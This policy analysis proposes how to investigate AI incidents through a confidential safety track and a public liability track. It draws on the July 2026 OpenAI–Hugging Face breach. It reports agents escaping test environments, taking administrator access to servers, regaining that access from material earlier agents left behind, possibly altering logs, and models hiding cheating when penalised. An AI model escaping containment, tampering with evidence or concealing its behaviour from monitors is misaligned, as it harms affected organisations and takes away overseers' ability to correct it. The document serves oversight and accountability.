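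The bill gives its strongest legal protection to auditors. People harmed by a catastrophe involving a model could sue its licensed auditor only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost money could not sue the auditor. Supporters could argue that few organisations would audit models if missing one danger might bankrupt them, but the rule also removes much of the financial penalty for careless audits.

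Employees would have less reason to feel safe. An auditor could refer violations to federal and state prosecutors, and would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding it. The audit section exempts assessment reports from federal freedom-of-information requests but does not stop claimants from obtaining them through discovery. Developers would have to keep the unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years, so a claimant could request years of the auditor's candid criticism, and hardly anyone could sue the auditor for errors in it.

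## How a two-track AI inquiry would work, step by step

None of the laws and bills described so far would create a full two-track inquiry into an AI incident. A legislature could assemble one from existing parts, such as HSSIB's confidential interviews, the NTSB's public reports and the hospital statute's exclusion of original records. It would mainly have to decide whether a public body or the developer promises witnesses confidentiality, and whether protection covers only what individuals say or also the developer's own analysis.

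### Deciding what to investigate

A law could require an inquiry only after actual harm, which is the standard in most of California's definition. That would keep the number of cases small but miss many warnings. A wider law could include near misses, such as an agent leaving its test environment without hurting anyone. A small board could not properly investigate all 80 or more losses of control mentioned in California's complaint. Developers could instead send a short report on every escape, and the board could choose a few for a full inquiry.

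The reporting threshold should be defined by what the agent did, because staff often can't judge the harm in the first few hours. OpenAI is writing a list of actions that trigger internal escalation. It includes attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security. A law could use similar wording and should explicitly cover models that a developer uses only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of that attack.

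The board also can't rely on developers alone to report incidents. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Australia learned from OpenAI about a breach of its health-care system 84 days after it happened. Victims, employees and other agencies should therefore be able to refer an event to the board. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of METR's findings on the forum LessWrong, suggested legislation that would force companies to submit to outside investigation of incidents above a set severity.

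The board would then have to decide where an incident begins and ends, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, has said that the known escapes formed one cluster, involving the same few models and testing procedures that the company has since dropped. If he is right, a single inquiry could cover them all without interviewing the same staff repeatedly. But his description suggests the problem is over, so the board should set the boundaries itself.

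### Preserving evidence before it changes

Some AI evidence disappears almost at once. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how long it lasts. The shortest-lived evidence is the working memory of the chips that run a model, which the next request may overwrite. Next is the full text the model was working from, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents, which investigators usually lose unless the system logged it. Stored logs and an agent's saved notes last longer. The model's parameters and training data last longest and often reveal the most about the cause, but usually only the developer has them.

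An order to preserve evidence can't recover what nobody recorded, so the law would also have to require logging in advance. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep an agent's activity logs and information about the tools it used. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) would add records of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and of which agents gave tasks to others. It also warns that the EU's six-month minimum retention period for some logs may end before anyone notices a gradual compromise. In late September 2026 OpenAI was reviewing logs that went back to January, and a developer that had kept only six months of logs would have lost the earliest ones. Longer storage is expensive and raises privacy concerns, so a legislature could require it only for logs of internal tests and agents' actions.

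Preserving evidence can also conflict with containing an incident. After the July attack, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the systems around them. Wiping the machines was sensible, but it destroys evidence unless someone copies them first. The company had done better on 5 July, when it took the affected server offline and preserved its storage. A board should accept copies or preserved storage as evidence and never make a developer leave a dangerous agent running for investigators.

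Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the records. METR analysed a copy of the agents' message board from 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to the servers holding the board by 19 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially changed the messages but couldn't rule it out. Developers could reduce this risk by continuously sending logs to storage that the agents cannot reach, and by taking a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which would no longer match if anyone edited the file.

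### What investigators can replay

Investigators of AI incidents can often follow an agent's log command by command, and may be able to give the same model the same task again. They therefore depend less on eyewitnesses than most accident investigators do. METR, for example, could reconstruct the agents' behaviour from transcripts without relying on anyone's memory.

Rerunning the model is less reliable than reading the log. Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that the result may depend on the model version, its settings, chance and the state of every tool it used. The developer may also have changed or retired the model. They propose "model version attestation", a timestamped proof that ties a behaviour to the exact version and conditions that produced it. No standard way of doing this exists yet, so investigators should report how often a behaviour recurs in repeated tests, and shouldn't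 treat one failed attempt to reproduce it as proof that it never happened.

The model's written reasoning can mislead too. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. Investigators would therefore need to compare the reasoning with the commands the agent actually ran.

The logs also leave out most of what people were thinking. In the invented case of the ignored alert, the log shows when the engineer opened the alert but not why they dismissed it. Confidential interviews would therefore be most useful for understanding human decisions, while evidence about the agent could usually stay outside the protected track.

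### Appointing the investigators

OpenAI invited METR, and Cruise's law firm led the inquiry into its driverless car collision. Both arrangements gave investigators quick access, but the company could restrict or withhold the results. A public board would be more independent but could know much less. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with a hypothetical AI assistant that steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can trace the behaviour to tampered training examples. The firm can use its own logs to reach a less certain conclusion. An outside regulator that sees only the assistant's answers can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what people fed it.

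The board would therefore need a legal right to inspect the model, its training records and the staff's messages, and enough engineers to understand them. It would also need computing power. OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute so that it could get through the transcripts. A less cooperative company could have slowed the review by keeping the lower limit. Buying enough capacity elsewhere would be expensive, and using a competitor's model would mean sending the developer's secrets to that competitor.

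The board should not be able to fine anyone, because that would create the conflict that the Care Quality Commission feared in a merger with HSSIB.

### One factual record for both tracks

The Air Force's safety board collects the evidence and then hands the non-privileged part to the accident board. An AI inquiry could give this job to a separate records team, which would serve both tracks from the start. The team should demand whole categories of records before anyone gives a confidential interview. Otherwise a developer could later argue that claimants should not have a damaging message because investigators found it only through a protected statement.

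Both tracks would work from the same index of each record's date, author and location. To check whether the transcripts from OpenAI were complete, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity. A records team could do the same with alerts or staff messages, and tell both tracks what was missing.

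It could also establish a single timeline. Pustozerova and colleagues note that computers in a distributed system may have inconsistent clocks. OpenAI's transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them and test its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. If a public team did this work once, an injured person would not have to pay an expert to repeat it.

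| Material | Safety investigators | Regulators and claimants | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, alerts and ordinary messages | Full access | Access through subpoena or discovery | Relevant extracts, without private or dangerous details |
| Model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) | Tests in a secure facility | Tests by approved experts, under a court order | Results of the tests |
| Confidential interviews | Full access | No access, but they can question the witness themselves | Lessons only, without names |
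| Draft analysis | Full access | No access to the board's drafts | Not published |
| Factual findings | Write them with the records team | Can use them as evidence | Published |
| Final opinion on the causes | Write it | Can read it, but not use it as evidence | Published |
| Recommendations | Write them | Can read them, but not use them as proof of fault | Published with the developer's replies |
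| Details that would help an attacker | Access in a secure facility | Access under a protective order | Withheld until they pass a separate security test |

The security test should be separate from the decision about confidentiality, because an ordinary log that a claimant is entitled to see may contain a dangerous detail. A security officer outside the company could assess whether publication would materially help someone repeat the attack, and set a date to review that decision. After OpenAI's agents exploited software made by JFrog, OpenAI told JFrog about one weakness on 6 July and published an account of it on 26 August. A delay like this gives the supplier time to fix a fault before the public learns about it.

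The attacker could also be another AI agent. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers might target incident reporting systems. A board holding detailed accounts of how agents escape would be an obvious target, so it would need much stronger security than an ordinary government archive.

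### Who promises confidentiality, and for what

A developer could make the promise itself. It already knows its own systems and can interview staff within hours, but it could later waive its privilege and blame the witness. A public body could make a stronger promise if a statute stopped courts, regulators and the employer from obtaining the interview, but its investigators might arrive days later. Staff would need to know before any early conversation with their employer that the statute would not protect it.

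A third possibility is an outside body like NASA's reporting programme, which would suit near misses but could not compel anyone to produce records after a disaster.

Deciding what to protect is harder. A narrow rule would cover individuals' statements to the board and the board's drafts. Claimants could still obtain the developer's internal review, unless an existing privilege covered it. A broad rule would protect that review too, which might persuade engineers to write down theories and recommendations that lawyers now tell investigators to leave out.

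The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena to OpenAI shows why those lawyers worry. In it, the Attorney General orders OpenAI to produce drafts and every earlier version of each document, and asks the company to keep supplying relevant material it obtains later. Suppose an analyst writes on Monday that managers may have ignored a warning, then corrects the draft on Wednesday after finding that they never received it. Without some other protection, both versions would go to the state.

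But a broad rule would give the most protection to the party with the most to hide. A legislature could protect the review only if the developer gave it to the board, disclosed the facts in it and repaired the faults it identified. State environmental audit laws often included the repair requirement. People would still argue over which sentences were facts. A narrow rule would be easier to apply, but companies would leave some analysis unwritten.

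### Interviewing witnesses

Before an interview, the board should give the witness a written explanation of the promise. The witness could bring a lawyer or a friend, but nobody from the employer should attend or ask the witness about it afterwards. The employer could not use the statement to dismiss or demote the witness, but it could still act on other evidence, such as a log showing that the witness had switched off the monitor.

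The promise would need exceptions for deliberate lies and for an immediate danger to life. If an engineer revealed that another agent was still running outside the company's control, the board would have to warn someone. It could do so without naming the engineer, although colleagues in a small team might guess.

Removing names would protect witnesses from AI companies less than it protects nurses or pilots. OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the model that led the July attack, so a finding about "a researcher who used the model" could identify its source to everyone in that group. The board could attribute findings to records where possible and combine similar remarks from several witnesses, but it would still have to leave some useful details out of the report.

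Even a list of withheld documents, like the one Alabama's subpoena requires, could reveal who had spoken. A statute could let the board certify how many statements it holds without identifying the witnesses. A judge could check the certification privately if someone suspected the board of hiding ordinary records among the statements.

Investigators also risk promising too much. The engineer may have to answer the same questions under oath a year later, and the confidentiality of the earlier answers would not excuse giving false ones then. Investigators should explain this at the start, even if it makes some witnesses more cautious.

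### Reaching and publishing conclusions

Like METR, the board would probably need AI to analyse the evidence from a large incident, and that analysis can contain serious errors. One of METR's analysis agents missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR checked what it could but had to accept much of their work unchecked. The board could give the same question to models from different developers and have people read a random sample of the transcripts. This would not catch an error that all the models made.

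Dehghantanha and Homayoun would have investigators grade each claim by the access they had to evidence for it. For example, the board could be confident that an agent opened an outside connection because three separate logs showed it, but much less confident that a change in training caused the behaviour. Readers would then know which findings another expert was most likely to overturn.

The developer should see a draft, because it may notice mistakes and trade secrets that outsiders miss. After OpenAI commented on METR's report, METR corrected errors and also changed the structure, emphasis and tone. Nothing suggests that these edits changed the substance, but outsiders can't compare the versions. A public board should publish the developer's objections and decide for itself whether to accept them.

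The board could issue an early report within about 30 days, listing the known facts and the repairs needed urgently, and publish its opinion on the causes later. The legislature would have to decide whether to bar that opinion only from private damages claims, as the law does for the NTSB's opinions, or also from suits by a state attorney general. A wider bar would make developers less defensive, but a state would have to pay to prove again what another part of government had already established.

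### Checking that the repairs work

The developer should answer each recommendation by a deadline, and the board should publish the reply. OpenAI's own safety governance bodies reviewed the repairs it announced in August. In late September, according to Newsroom America, the company disclosed that agents had again reached the public internet without permission, the first such incident since it had taken preventive measures. An outside follow-up could establish whether a repair had failed or OpenAI had never applied it to that test.

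For an AI system, checking would also involve retesting the model, in case it has only learned to avoid the monitor. The board should use tests that the developer has not used in training, and repeat them on the next model. Otherwise, the board could close a recommendation because the company no longer runs the faulty model, even though its successor has the same fault.

### How a protected track could hide evidence

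| Route | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling ordinary records as safety material | Protect only statements to the board and the board's drafts, with private review by a judge in disputes | Staff may write less in ordinary messages |
| Setting a narrow scope | Let the board set and widen the scope, and publish what it left out | Longer inquiries and more intrusion into the company's secrets |
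| Delaying publication | Deadlines for early reports, with no automatic pause in lawsuits | More mistakes in early findings and duplicated questioning |
| Leaving recommendations unpublished | Publish every recommendation, any later change and the developer's reply | Claimants get a list of possible failings, and boards may soften their wording |
| Silencing staff | Let witnesses repeat what they know to regulators and courts, and forbid retaliation | Less control over trade secrets, and witnesses may reveal clues about their interviews |

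Relabelling is especially tempting for safety documents written in the ordinary course of work. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times passage reporting that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly for the models to be released on time. Under the design, those emails would be original records. The employees could describe them to the board in confidence, but the company could not then withhold the emails themselves.

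A narrow scope can conceal as much as secrecy. METR listed the subjects it could not cover, and a public board should do the same and explain why it left each one out. The power to widen the scope matters because a subject's importance may not be clear until the evidence arrives.

Delay can help a company even when nobody is trying to hide anything. If a court has to wait two years for the board, witnesses will forget details and the developer may retire several more models. Running both tracks at once avoids this, but staff may face two sets of interviews in the same month. A shared factual record would reduce the repetition.

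Confidentiality could also silence witnesses if it bound them as well as the board. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* quotes the 15 state attorneys general as demanding protection for staff who reported "any unlawful or harmful activities by OpenAI", as well as for protected whistleblowing. A statute could create that protection, which a demand letter can't. The statute would still have to let a company discipline someone who published a dangerous technical detail for no good reason, and employers would probably claim this exception too often.

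### Applying the design to the Hugging Face incident

No investigator or court has tested a two-track design on the July 2026 incident. This section is an original analysis based on the published evidence. It assumes an independent board with power to compel evidence, a duty to report escapes even when they cause no harm, and the narrow form of protection, which keeps individuals' statements and the board's drafts confidential but not OpenAI's internal analysis.

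The duty to report could have applied as early as 26 May, when staff saw an agent reach the internet, and would almost certainly have applied to the alert of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists that alert as one of several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A report on 27 June would have reached the board two weeks before agents began attacking Hugging Face's servers.

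This might not have prevented the attack. The on-call staff thought the test could continue, so they might also have thought the event too minor to report. Even a prompt report might have waited in a queue with dozens of others. The board would have had a better chance after responders discovered the server takeover on 5 July. It could have asked who had approved restarting the tests on 7 July and on what evidence. But it would have had only six days, and unless the law also let it order a pause, OpenAI could have gone ahead anyway.

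The inquiry afterwards would have differed more. Unlike METR, the board could have asked the on-call staff why they advised on 27 June that the run could continue, and whether anyone had mentioned the release schedule. The last question matters because of the executives' reported answer to the two employees, although no published evidence connects that exchange with the June decision.

Each possible reason would suggest a different remedy. Staff who misunderstood the message board need training and better alerts, while staff who lacked authority need a clear right to stop a test. If staff feared delaying a release, neither remedy would help much, and the board would have to address the executives who set the schedule. The public could have read which explanation the evidence supported without learning which responder had said what. Colleagues might still have been able to work out who was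 on call that night.

The board would also have preserved more evidence. It could have copied the staff's messages from late June and sent later logs to storage outside the agents' reach. It could have examined the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, which METR's terms excluded. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model by the time METR arrived. A board could have tested a copy in an isolated facility, but the model had just broken out of OpenAI's, so the board would have needed a facility it trusted to contain the model.

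A two-track inquiry would have changed California's case less than either side might expect. The state could still have demanded the alert, the messages and the on-call log, questioned staff under oath and sought penalties. The shared index would have made it harder for OpenAI and the state to disagree about what records existed. OpenAI could still have contested the subpoenas, and a developer that expects to lose a lawsuit has reason to contest them under any design.

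Alabama's Request 8, which seeks the names of staff who had raised concerns about testing, is a harder test. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern* concludes that the request and the 15 states' demand for whistleblower protection work together. An attorney general may want the names to protect those employees or hear their evidence, but an employee deciding whether to send a warning can't be sure of that.

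What Alabama could obtain would depend on when and where someone raised the concern. It could obtain a warning that an employee had emailed to a manager in April, including the employee's name, but not what the same employee first told the board in a confidential interview. A rule that hid such emails would hide some of the best evidence that executives knew of a danger.

The legislature could add a rule under which OpenAI would produce the warnings with only each author's name replaced by a number, and the state could ask a judge for a particular name if it needed that person as a witness. This would slow the state's investigation, and it might not hide an author whose identity was obvious from the email. But it would let Alabama find out what OpenAI's managers had been told without first collecting the names of everyone who had told them.
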